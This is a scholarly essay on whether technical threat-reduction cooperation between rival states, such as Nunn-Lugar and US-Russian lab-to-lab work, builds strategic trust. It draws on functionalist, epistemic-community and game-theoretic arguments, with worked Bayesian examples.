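# Does technical threat-reduction cooperation between rivals build strategic trust?

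## What is the claim, and what would count as trust?

Threat-reduction cooperation is joint practical work by rival states against a danger to both, such as the theft of nuclear material or an epidemic. The best-known example is the US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, also called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. From 1991 it paid to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. Around the same time, American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began running projects directly together, which participants called lab-to-lab work. In both efforts, engineers worked together on practical tasks such as fitting locks and counting plutonium. Treaty negotiations and summits are a separate activity, although they often make this cooperation possible.

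Few people doubt that technical cooperation between rivals can reduce the danger it targets. Some scholars and many practitioners hold that it also builds strategic trust, meaning a government's belief that its rival would rather cooperate than exploit it on national security matters beyond the project. Others hold that any trust it creates is limited to the project. The answer matters to governments because a project with modest technical returns may still be worth its cost and security risks if it also builds strategic trust. Otherwise, the reduction in danger alone has to justify them.

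### The claim and its denial

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory and a leading figure in the lab-to-lab work, makes the claim about as strongly as anyone. In his *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a history of that work, he describes a progression that began with joint science because both sides wanted it. Working together showed the weapons scientists that their counterparts were as patriotic as they were, and their suspicion faded. Work on nuclear security followed, and each side gained confidence in the safety of the two stockpiles. He writes that this left a "reservoir of trust and good will" that could serve both countries later.

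The argument extends to strategic trust only if governments then draw on that reservoir. Functionalism, the theory that cooperation on technical tasks gradually leads states into political cooperation, gives a reason to expect this. The full claim is therefore that technical work changes what one government believes about the other, even on matters the engineers did not work on.

A good sceptic accepts that the cooperation succeeded technically and created friendships, but argues that rival governments cooperate when a danger frightens them both and stop when cooperating becomes politically damaging, without either changing its opinion of the other. Hecker's own account supports this. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to authorise meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists. US officials treated scientific and nuclear energy projects as a favour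 to Russia, while Russian officials treated security projects as a favour to the United States. After two decades of joint work, the two governments were bargaining over the work itself. Hecker replies that the scientists still had goodwill towards each other and needed only official encouragement. He may well be right, but if governments can leave that goodwill unused, it does not yet amount to trust between them.

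### Whose trust?

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up different levels of trust. Trust between individuals is the easiest to find. *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review in *Physics Today*, argues that personal relationships between American and Russian experts could still help overcome obstacles after almost all official nuclear cooperation had ended.

Trust between organisations is harder to define. A laboratory, ministry or army trusts its counterpart when, under its rules and routines, it gives the other side access or accepts the other side's data, regardless of who holds the job. For example, The Diplomat (2023) reports that Australian and Japanese officers work inside the staff structure of US Indo-Pacific Command, while Russian and Iranian officers do not. Such an arrangement can continue after the people who made it have left, whereas a friendship between two laboratory directors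 may end when one retires.

Strategic trust is trust between governments. Ku and Mitzen (2022) argue that even when two leaders shake hands at a summit, the trust is not only between two people, because audiences also see two states. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler gives personal bonds a larger role in *Trusting Enemies*, and the reviewers in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) press him on this. Keren Yarhi-Milo calls it the aggregation issue: a leader is rarely the only person who matters, and a rapprochement has to extend beyond the leaders to last. In one of Wheeler's cases, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other, but Pakistan's military leaders wrecked the rapprochement.

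Janice Gross Stein describes an opposite case. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, but Sadat's visit to Israel led most of Israel's senior leaders to read his intentions correctly. After two years of hard bargaining, the two countries reached an agreement that has held for decades. So personal trust between leaders is not enough for a settlement between states, and it seems not to be required either. If that holds for heads of government, warm relations between laboratory scientists are even weaker evidence of trust between their states.

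### What trust is not

*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), a study of trust in arms control, quotes a definition by Aaron Hoffman that suits the present question. Hoffman defines trust as a willingness to place one's interests under someone else's control, in a particular context, on the uncertain belief that the other will protect them even at some loss to itself. Trust in this sense means accepting vulnerability. Game theorists define it more narrowly, as a probability about the other side's preferences. The paper also distinguishes the belief that the other side means no harm from the belief that it can deliver what it promises. An American official in the 1990s could have believed in a Russian counterpart's good intentions but doubted that his ministry could pay its guards.

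Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka dispute using vulnerability as the mark of trust, arguing that people who really trust feel little or none, because trust removes the sense of risk. Wheeler and colleagues reply that this may describe Britain and the United States but not former enemies who are still cautious with each other. For rivals, their reply seems right. Vulnerability is also a more practical test, since historians can more easily document what a government exposed to its rival than what its leaders felt.

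Cooperation between two states is weak evidence of what either believes about the other, because shared interest can produce the same behaviour without trust. The Asan Institute (2014), a South Korean think tank, published an argument that most American alliances rest on shared interests and very few on mutual trust. One example of cooperation based on shared interest is the counter-terrorism work that Jiang Zemin and George W. Bush developed in 2001, a few months after American and Chinese military aircraft collided over the South China Sea. States can also hedge while they cooperate. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles studied Europe's microstates over several centuries and found that most agree only to arrangements with protections such as opt-out clauses.

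Predictability is weaker than trust. The Diplomat calls it unimaginable that the United States would trust China as it trusts Britain, and proposes a more modest aim, the belief that a government's stated intentions match its actual ones. That belief would be worth having, but it is not enough for strategic trust, because a government that announced hostile aims and then pursued them would also meet the standard.

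Verification is the hardest of these to separate from trust. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, Reagan described its inspection rules with the proverb "trust, but verify". Wheeler and colleagues set out two readings of how verification relates to trust. In the first, verification substitutes for trust, so a demand for more inspectors is a sign of less trust. The Obama administration defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in those terms. In the second, which they favour, intrusive inspection makes a state vulnerable, so leaders accept it only from a rival they already partly trust. Each reading can be true of different agreements. An American inspector inside a Russian plutonium store is there to check on the Russians, but they also chose to admit him, so his presence alone does not show whether verification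 is replacing trust or depending on it. A better sign of trust is a change over time, such as a government asking for less checking when the stakes have stayed the same.

### The phrase in Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials differ on whether trust must come before cooperation or can result from it. In February 2012 Xi Jinping, then vice president, told an American audience that strategic trust was the foundation for mutually beneficial cooperation, as Beijing Review (2012) reported. In talks with Joe Biden on the same visit, he tied strategic trust to respect for each side's core interests and named Taiwan and Tibet, according to the Shanghai news site Shine's *Xi calls for deeper strategic mutual trust with US*. Tong Zhao, then a doctoral student who had observed unofficial US–China talks, wrote in The Diplomat that Americans expect cooperation on small, specific matters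 to build trust from the bottom up, while the Chinese side thinks technical work will go well only after political agreement at the top (*How to Engage China*, 2011). As a result, he wrote, a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan could easily derail talks on nuclear security.

On July 17, 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China was holding off on a new round of arms control consultations because American arms sales to Taiwan and other acts had undermined mutual trust. The two governments had met for such consultations in November 2023. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, reports that the Americans hoped to learn more about China's nuclear forces at that meeting. On his reading, the Chinese were looking for a sign that Washington might give up "strategic competition", and saw none.

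American officials now make smaller claims for such talks. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that on November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue with China on advanced AI as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstanding. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Two days later, Liu Haixing, a senior Chinese Communist Party official, spoke of upholding mutual respect and strengthening the foundation for "strategic stability" between the countries, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026).

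In Chinese official speech, "trust" is partly a demand about American conduct. When Beijing suspends talks and cites a loss of trust, it may be applying linkage, which means withholding cooperation in one field to punish conduct in another. The announcement does not show that Chinese leaders have changed their minds about American intentions, but a test of the claim has to look for beliefs about intentions. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), Lieberthal and Wang, an American and a Chinese scholar, define the opposite of strategic trust. For them, strategic distrust is the perception that the other side will pursue its main long-term goals at concerted cost to one's own core interests. A review, *Strategic Distrust in the Age of China's Rise* (2012), quotes their warning that "strategic" here refers to the long run and is not a synonym for "military".

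### Five tests

Since the word covers so much, it helps to break the claim into questions that a historian could answer from the record.

1. Was the technical task done? Hecker can point to a Russian complex from which nobody stole, sold or diverted a nuclear weapon. Success of this kind does not demonstrate trust, and some of it might have come without American help. But a project that achieved nothing gave its participants little reason to think better of each other.

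2. Did the participants come to trust each other? Memoirs are plentiful here and flattering, because the people who write them are mostly those who valued the work. It is more telling when someone gave access or information that he could have withheld. Long contact can also end badly. Kulacki quotes a Chinese veteran of almost twenty years of unofficial nuclear talks who had "lost heart" in the process.

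3. Did cooperation move into new fields? This is what scholars call spillover. The passage from joint physics to joint security work inside the same laboratories counts for something. Cooperation between ministries that had no part in the original project would count for more.

4. Did either government lower its guard on an unrelated security matter? It might have thinned out forces facing the rival, relaxed a demand for inspection or, in its internal estimates, rated the rival as less hostile. The matter has to be unrelated, because a concession within the project may simply be the price of the project. Of the five questions this one comes closest to strategic trust itself.

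5. Did the work survive a crisis? Survival is welcome but ambiguous. It can mean that trust absorbed the shock. It can also mean compartmentalization, where both governments keep the project separate from the rest of the relationship so that neither affects the other.

The combination of answers is more informative than any single answer. If a project met its goals and its participants became friends, but neither government became less guarded in any other area, the sceptics are right about that case. They are still right if the project also survived a crisis, though it was more durable than many of them would have predicted.

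### Which came first?

Even a case that met every test would not prove that cooperation built trust. Rivals tend to start cooperating when their relations are already improving, so any goodwill that appears later may come entirely from that improvement.

In the American and Russian case, trust between leaders may have come before most of the technical contact. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985 and pledged not to seek military superiority. Wheeler and colleagues contend that Gorbachev's growing trust in Reagan was a necessary but not sufficient condition of the INF Treaty. PONARS Eurasia's *Doomed to Cooperate* traces the idea of lab-to-lab work to the joint verification experiments that followed the 1986 Reykjavik summit. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, the laboratories began collaborating on Russian nuclear security only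 in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The Soviet collapse may also have caused both the cooperation and the apparent trust. It left nuclear sites short of money, and American engineers came in because of that danger. It also made a nuclear confrontation between the two countries much less likely, as Hecker himself says, and that alone could have reassured American planners. The cause of the decline is also unclear. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) dates the faltering of joint work on nuclear materials to the late 1990s, well before the break of 2014. Worsening political relations may have undermined the work, or its managers may have run it badly. The article favours an explanation within the programme, as cooperation went best when officials set goals and found money while scientists built trust and oversaw the work on the ground.

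The most useful case would be a project that continued while political relations worsened, because improving relations could not then explain any trust that appeared. Researchers could compare whether the ministries that took part viewed the rival more favorably than other ministries of the same government did, and whether relations worsened less than they did between rivals with no joint work. The project's survival alone would not establish trust, because a project may last through a bad decade only because nobody powerful thought it worth stopping.

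Projects begun at a low point in relations would help for the same reason, as would periods when trust fell despite plentiful contact. Wang (2021), looking back on the report about US-China distrust that he wrote with Lieberthal nine years earlier, observes that the two countries had no lack of communication, talks and visits before the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of that contact was not threat reduction, so it does not refute the claim, but it does count against the idea that contact of any kind is enough to build trust.

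The main cases, in order of date:

- 1950s to 1980: American and Soviet work against polio and smallpox
- From 1986: US–Soviet joint verification experiments
- From 1991: Cooperative Threat Reduction in the former Soviet Union
- 1992 to 2014: US–Russian lab-to-lab work
- From the mid-1990s: US–Chinese nuclear exchanges
- From the 2000s: US–Chinese work on infectious disease
- 2026: the US–China dialogue and incident channel on AI

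## How might technical work between rivals lead to wider trust?

For technical cooperation to build strategic trust, its effects must spread from the people who do the work to the people who set security policy. An American engineer who counts plutonium beside a Russian colleague may come to like him, but defence ministers do not share that experience. Scholars have proposed two main routes. Functionalists expect the work itself to create needs and interests that bring governments closer together. Other scholars study epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs about a problem and advise governments on it. These scholars expect the experts to change how officials on both sides understand the danger. Neither group of scholars set out chiefly to explain trust, and applying their arguments to it requires some added steps.

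### Mitrany: start with the task

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in Britain, published the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* in 1943. Many internationalists of the time imagined moving at least some political powers from nation-states to a global organisation or a world state (Rosenboim, 2013). Mitrany thought this was the wrong place to start, because governments would not vote to give up their sovereignty and a long argument about a world constitution would mostly remind them of what divided them.

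1. Governments pick a need that crosses borders and that none of them can meet well alone, such as managing a river or running an air transport system.
2. They give the task to a body designed for it, with only the powers and members that the task requires. A shipping body and a railway body need not have the same members.
3. They leave sovereignty alone. Each state keeps its formal independence, though in practice it shares a little of it whenever the joint body makes a decision.
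4. People come to rely on these bodies. As the number of them grows, war would disrupt more of daily life, and some of the loyalty that people gave only to their state passes to the bodies that serve them.

One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to manage a river basin spanning seven states without having to redraw their boundaries.

Mitrany's claims were more modest than the forecast of steady progress towards world government that critics often attribute to him. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers would rather fight over theories than work together on a problem, and wrote, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." Even Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist, who taught that states pursue power above all, admired him. Morgenthau wrote the introduction when an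 American publisher reissued the pamphlet in the 1960s, and he tied the future of civilisation to the success of the functional approach.

Mitrany's last step, the shift in loyalty, is the doubtful one for threat reduction. His tasks were mostly services that many people would use and notice, but few people use a plutonium store or notice when it is guarded well. The public therefore has no service to grow attached to, and any shift in loyalty would have to happen among a small number of officials and scientists.

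### Ernst Haas: self-interest and spillover

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought Mitrany had left out the politics. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four neighbours had put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority. His theory, neofunctionalism, relied more on people pursuing their own advantage than on habit.

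Suppose six governments abolish their tariffs on coal under a shared High Authority. Producers find that national railways still charge more for foreign coal, so they press for common transport rules. Employers and trade unions organise across borders to lobby the High Authority because its decisions now affect them. Its officials encourage this, since every new task enlarges their role. Cooperation spreads to new fields without anyone having planned it, which is the original meaning of spillover. Haas expected some of these groups to direct their loyalties and expectations towards the High Authority in time.

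He did not expect it to happen everywhere. In the early 1960s he listed the background conditions that had helped in Western Europe: pluralist societies in which organised interests could press their governments, advanced industrial economies, and elites with broadly similar ideologies. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) he also rejected Mitrany's clean division between welfare and power. He thought experts could advance cooperation only where governments' aims already overlapped to some degree.

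In 1965 French president Charles de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from the Council of the European Economic Community for about seven months, although French farmers and firms were gaining from membership. Haas conceded that he had underrated leaders who put national purpose above economic gain, and that cooperation built on narrow interests breaks down easily under such a leader. By 1975 he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent, including his own.

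### What two armed rivals lack

The pairs of rival states that matter here meet few of Haas's conditions. The United States is a pluralist society, but the Soviet Union was not and China is not, so a Chinese laboratory that benefits from joint work cannot campaign for it against the wishes of the party leadership. American and Soviet elites also did not share an ideology. Russia in the 1990s came closest to meeting the conditions, since its nuclear institutes were short of money, had a strong stake in American projects and could lobby for them. But even then there was no equivalent of the High Authority, a joint body with its own powers and a reason to look for new tasks.

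Western Europe had another advantage. France and West Germany were former enemies, but by the 1950s they had the same protector in the United States and the same adversary in the Soviet Union. French ministers had less need to ask whether German steel would soon be used against France. American officials, by contrast, have to ask whether almost anything they might show Chinese engineers could be used against the United States.

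The record was disappointing even without such worries. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Peter Haas (1992) reviewed earlier studies of cooperation in technical fields, including one on European technology programmes. The studies found that governments guarded their autonomy in these fields as jealously as in security, and became less willing to coordinate as they noticed the political drawbacks. Many foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that encroached on their responsibilities. Haas concluded that, contrary to Mitrany's hopes, technical issues had turned out much like conventional high politics.

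A functionalist has two decent replies. The first is that spillover between closely related tasks does not require a pluralist society. A fence around a plutonium store is of limited use if nobody knows how much plutonium is inside, so a project to guard material creates a need to count it, and then for training and regulation. This is a functional link of the kind Ernst Haas described, but it stays within nuclear security and does nothing obvious to change either side's view of, for example, the other's intentions in Europe. The second reply is that Mitrany only asked governments to begin, and that twenty years of joint work is too short a trial. That may be so, but a theory that sets no time limit is hard to test, and a government deciding whether to fund a project needs some idea of when the benefits will come.

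### Peter Haas: from expert advice to policy

Peter Haas looked for the mechanism in ideas. The epistemic communities of his theory are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Their members have four things in common:

- **Values:** principled beliefs that give them a reason to act.
- **Causal beliefs:** an account of what produces the problem and how particular policies would change it.
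- **Tests of validity:** agreed criteria for weighing evidence in their field.
- **A policy enterprise:** shared practices directed at the problem, in the belief that human welfare will benefit.

A profession is not enough. Haas points out that people who share a faith in the scientific method can still read ambiguous data in different ways, so two physicists who disagree about what starts an arms race do not belong to the same community. (AI researchers, many of whom disagree about how dangerous advanced systems will be, would have some trouble with causal beliefs.)

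When leaders cannot estimate the consequences of a problem, they turn to experts, though it often takes a crisis before they admit their uncertainty. The experts explain what causes what and, in doing so, influence what the leaders take the national interest to be. If leaders continue to need them, the experts gain positions and authority in ministries and international secretariats, where they can influence policy from day to day. If members of the same expert community hold similar positions abroad, the policies of several governments may converge. Haas thinks such cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

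Haas reports that the US federal government's scientific and technical staff grew from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983. But he acknowledges that studies of American science policy had found experts' influence to be slight and passing at best, and that when experts split into camps, officials tended to settle the issue on political grounds. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry examined the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only in areas at some distance from political conflict.

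Scholars also disagree about how leaders treat expert advice after a crisis. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice. Others expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves their existing goals, in which case the experts they pick change nothing. The contributors tried to distinguish between these possibilities by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries with and without an active expert community. This method is reasonable but hard to apply to a rival that keeps its deliberations secret.

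Haas's theory has a more basic difficulty in explaining strategic trust, which is a belief about a rival's intentions. According to Haas, leaders want epistemic communities to explain physical and social processes, not to guess at the intentions of others. His theory can therefore explain how two rivals come to agree on how a virus spreads or how a missile defence affects the arms race, even if neither revises its opinion of what the other wants.

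Technical work can still affect trust indirectly, by correcting misperceptions of other states' intentions, which Haas also notes are most likely under uncertainty. If American analysts mistake a Russian early-warning radar for part of a missile shield, a technical explanation can remove the unfounded suspicion. Some distrust between rivals probably rests on such errors, so correcting them could be valuable, though it would not help with distrust that is well founded.

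### How American arms control ideas reached Moscow

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) is the best-known application of the theory to armed rivals. Adler argues that a group of American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control, the US government adopted it, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and took legal form in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

In the 1950s, when advocates of disarmament wanted fewer weapons and most officers wanted better ones, a group of scientists and strategists, some of them economists, began to argue that the main danger was instability. If either side thought it could destroy the other's missiles in a first strike, or feared that the other side thought so, both would have a reason to shoot early in a crisis. They proposed that each side have forces that could survive an attack, and that neither build defences that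 would weaken the other's retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote what Adler considers the best short statement of the theory.

Adler describes an evolutionary process in which experts produce an idea, a government selects it, and it then spreads to other governments. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so abstract models influenced leaders' expectations in place of experience. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a secret government study of American defences in 1957 and came away convinced that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war was not feasible. Military officers were harder to persuade, and most of the senior ones found the new theories odd because these seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

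The next step was to persuade the Soviet side, through official negotiations and through unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together Eastern and Western scientists since 1957. A scholar whom Adler quotes says that Western participants in early arms control talks often expected to convince their Eastern counterparts by logic. But when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected the argument. Five years later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defences.

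If Adler is right about all this, he has shown that rivals can come to share an idea, but this idea was made for governments that do not trust each other. Mutual deterrence assumes that the other side might attack if it could get away with it. A Soviet planner could accept every step of Schelling's reasoning and still believe that the United States was implacably hostile. The treaty did leave both countries open to attack, and accepting vulnerability is part of Hoffman's definition of trust, which Wheeler and colleagues use. But that definition also requires a belief that the other side will protect one's interests. Instead of relying on such a belief, each superpower relied on its own ability to retaliate and used its own satellites to check that the other was complying.

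It is also uncertain how much the shared idea contributed to the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, without firm agreement on what arms control is for. American supporters of the ABM Treaty pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union through the same treaty. If the Americans did not agree on its purpose, the Soviet signature is weak evidence that they had persuaded Moscow of the idea. Soviet leaders may simply have wanted to stop an American missile defence that they expected to be better than their own.

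Adler partly answers this by describing the American community as a collection of factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals, so an idea can affect policy without full agreement behind it. This seems plausible, though it greatly loosens the requirement of shared causal beliefs. He also draws on Joseph Nye, who held that limited security agreements create stable expectations. These expectations, which amount to predictability rather than trust, include the expectation that negotiations should continue during an international crisis.

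It also depends on governments continuing to want it. The closing essay of the same journal issue, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), attributes experts' lasting influence mainly to the institutions they help create, and accepts that cooperation may depend on whether states use their power to support the practices. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States, where the idea had originated, withdrew in 2002.

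### Evangelista: getting through to a closed state

Adler says more about where the ideas came from than about who in Moscow had to accept them. Evangelista (1995) addresses the second question in *The paradox of state strength*, a study of Soviet and Russian policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences. He argues that a country's domestic structure determines how much a network of experts can achieve there.

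In a centralised state, outsiders have few ways to reach policymakers. Archival files cited in *The paradox of state strength* show how limited access to the Soviet Union's leaders was in 1960. On January 5 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote to a colleague in Moscow to propose a meeting of scientists in Geneva, which might help settle technical disagreements in the official test ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the committee's Secretariat took up the request on February 23. Soviet scientists could not attend a conference abroad, let alone propose a policy, without the party's approval.

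The same structure helps once the experts have persuaded the leader, because few others can block him. In the 1980s the physicists Evgenii Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had both American contacts and access to the Soviet leadership. A delegation from the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow in 1983 and began a dialogue on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in 1986 Velikhov's Academy let American scientists install seismic instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Evangelista credits a transnational community of disarmament proponents with considerable success on both testing and strategic defences in these years.

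Evangelista finds that as the Soviet system opened up after 1989, the experts were freer to promote their policies but less able than before to get them carried out, because other institutions and interests could now resist what the leader had approved. Ernst Haas had counted political openness as a condition for spillover, but in the Soviet case it reduced the experts' effect on policy.

There is more reason to see trust in Evangelista's case than in Adler's. The influence Evangelista describes extended beyond technical subjects to debates on restructuring conventional forces and to the concept of "common security", the view that neither side could be safe at the other's expense. That view is hard to hold if one believes the rival is set on exploiting any weakness. Opening the area around a test site to foreign instruments was also a concession that a suspicious government would normally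 avoid.

Other facts weaken this case. The United States went on testing throughout the Soviet moratorium, and Moscow resumed its own tests in February 1987, so the halt looks more like an offer than a settled belief about American intentions. It is also unclear whether the scientists changed Gorbachev's mind. He may have favoured Velikhov because he already agreed with him, a common problem when leaders choose their own experts. Evangelista was aware of this problem, and for a book he was then writing he planned to compare issues with and without transnational experts, and with and without a political opening for them to use. Even if the experts were decisive, their influence depended heavily on Gorbachev's power, and a successor who preferred other advisers could have ended it as quickly as it began.

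### Can technical work be kept apart from politics?

Mitrany's method assumes that governments will treat some tasks as technical and keep their political disputes out of them. Epistemic communities depend on a similar separation, because much of an expert's authority comes from the belief that their advice does not serve a side. Peter Haas himself doubts that technical and political questions can be neatly separated. He notes that even decisions that seem technical usually involve who gets what and who bears the burden.

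Technical work is even harder to separate from politics when the rivals are armed. An accurate count of plutonium helps the other side estimate how many weapons a country could build, and a discussion of how to secure a warhead can reveal how it works. Both governments also have to see the two as separate. If Chinese officials believe, as Tong Zhao reported, that technical work can go well only after political agreement at the top, then an American who proposes a modest technical project as a first step is asking them to accept in advance that it can go well without that agreement.

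If the two governments could completely separate the technical work from their wider relationship, a quarrel over Taiwan or Ukraine would not disrupt the project, but any trust built through the project would not spread to those disputes either. If they let the two mix, trust could spread, but so could hostility, and either government could make its cooperation on the project conditional on concessions elsewhere.

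Defenders reply that the separation does not have to be permanent. Ernst Haas expected cooperation to become more political as it grew, since more groups would have something at stake, and he saw this as part of how it spread. The work might need its technical label only until it starts. Separate projects can also be linked through the people involved. Velikhov could arrange for American seismologists to work in Kazakhstan and also advise Gorbachev on arms control, so he could use what he learned in one role in the other. Research on contact between hostile groups deals with how people who meet come to see each other, and in this case one of those people could also speak to the Soviet leader.

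This reply is persuasive, but it narrows the claim. It would apply to lab-to-lab work only to the extent that laboratory directors had a say in wider policy and their governments wanted to hear their views. Most engineers who fit locks and count plutonium have no such say, however much they come to trust the people they work with.

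## When does a rival's cooperation reveal its intentions?

Functionalists and students of epistemic communities trace trust to the way joint work changes the people who take part. Game theorists ask what a government can infer about its rival's intentions from the rival's actions. Trust can form this way without friendships between engineers or a scientist who has access to the leader. If Russia joins a project that a hostile Russia would have avoided, American officials have a reason to think better of its intentions. But a hostile Russia would probably have joined many of the projects that Russia did join, so its participation in those is weak evidence of good intentions.

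### How much trust does cooperation need?

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which states are either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Each government knows its own kind but not its rival's. Trust, in this model, is the probability a government assigns to its rival being trustworthy.

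Both states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each then receives one of four payoffs:

- R, if both cooperate
- T, if it defects while its rival cooperates, so that it exploits the rival
- P, if both defect
- S, if it cooperates while its rival defects

A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation (R) to exploiting a rival that cooperates (T), while an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse. For both kinds, being exploited (S) is the worst outcome, worse than mutual defection (P). An untrustworthy state therefore does better by defecting, whatever it expects the other side to do.

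A trustworthy state has a harder decision. Suppose it gives its rival a probability p of being trustworthy, and expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate. If it cooperates, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it defects, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. It should cooperate when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

and then to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

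P − S is the loss from cooperating with an untrustworthy rival, and R − T is the gain from cooperating with a trustworthy one. The larger the possible loss compared with the gain, the more trust a state needs before it cooperates.

The derivation assumes that a trustworthy rival will cooperate, but the rival has to make the same calculation. If it trusts the other state too little, it will defect despite its good intentions. Two trustworthy states can end up in an arms race because each fears the other, a problem scholars call the security dilemma.

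As a hypothetical example, suppose the American government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Russia is trustworthy, and is considering deep cuts in its nuclear forces. Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The 0.3 chance is below the threshold of 2/3, so the government should not make the cuts. Its expected payoff would be 1.2 from cooperating and 2.3 from defecting.

Now suppose the proposal is to help Russia guard a plutonium store. If the Russians cheat, the Americans lose some money and equipment but are hardly less safe, so S rises to 1.8 while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold falls to about 0.17, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.46, compared with 2.3 for defecting. The American government should take part, even though its opinion of Russia has not changed since it refused the cuts.

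### What does a government learn when its rival joins?

Whether the plutonium project should change that opinion depends on how much more often trustworthy states would join than untrustworthy ones. Even an untrustworthy Russia would want American money and want to keep its plutonium from thieves. Suppose, then, that 95% of trustworthy rivals and 85% of untrustworthy ones would join.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new belief. Before Russia decides, the chance that it is trustworthy and will join is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the chance that it is untrustworthy and will join is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If it joins, the probability that it is trustworthy is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.595), or about 0.32.

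A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take, such as withdrawing forces it would need for an attack. In a hypothetical case, 60% of trustworthy rivals would withdraw such forces, but only 10% of untrustworthy ones would.

| Act | Trustworthy rivals who would do it | Untrustworthy rivals who would do it | Belief if the rival does it | Belief if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
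| Joining nuclear security work | 95% | 85% | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The act that requires a large sacrifice raises the American government's trust in its rival above the 0.67 needed for the arms cuts. Joining the security work leaves that trust almost at its starting level, but refusing would have cut it by more than half, because so few trustworthy states would refuse. Refusing cooperation that requires little sacrifice can therefore lower trust more than accepting it raises trust.

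On these numbers, Russia would have to join fourteen small projects to raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.67, and each would have to count as independent evidence. They probably would not, because if fear of theft explains why a hostile government joined the first project, it also explains why it joined the next thirteen.

### Why the model predicts compartmentalization

After Russia joins, the American belief of 0.32 is well above the threshold for guarding plutonium and well below the threshold for arms cuts. The two governments can therefore keep protecting the store together while they aim missiles at each other, without inconsistency. In the model, this compartmentalization results from the small risk in guarding plutonium, the large risk in cutting arms and how little each side learns from the work. It doesn't require an agreement to keep politics out of the project.

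The project could also survive worsening relations, since American trust could fall from 0.32 to 0.17 before leaving became the better choice.

Shared danger and safeguards make threat reduction easy to start, but they also make it a weak signal of intentions because they give even a hostile government reasons to join. A project would reveal more if it required something a hostile state would hate to give. Russia's opening of sensitive nuclear sites to Americans might therefore be a stronger signal, and the choice of project would matter for the same reason in any similar effort on AI.

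This result depends on the assumption that 85% of untrustworthy states would join. If only 40% would, joining would raise the belief that a state is trustworthy to 0.50. A defender of threat reduction could fairly object that the sceptic assumed the conclusion by choosing the higher figure. The dispute is then a historical one about what a hostile Russian government would have done in the 1990s. Nobody can observe that government, but historians can ask what Russia gave up by taking part and whether it had other ways to get the money.

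### Can rivals find the right first step?

Kydd himself is more hopeful. In his model the two states meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can be smaller or larger than those of the second. If the states met only once, halving all four payoffs would not change the threshold, because it is a ratio. But when a second meeting follows, a small risk in the first may be worth taking because of what it could make possible later.

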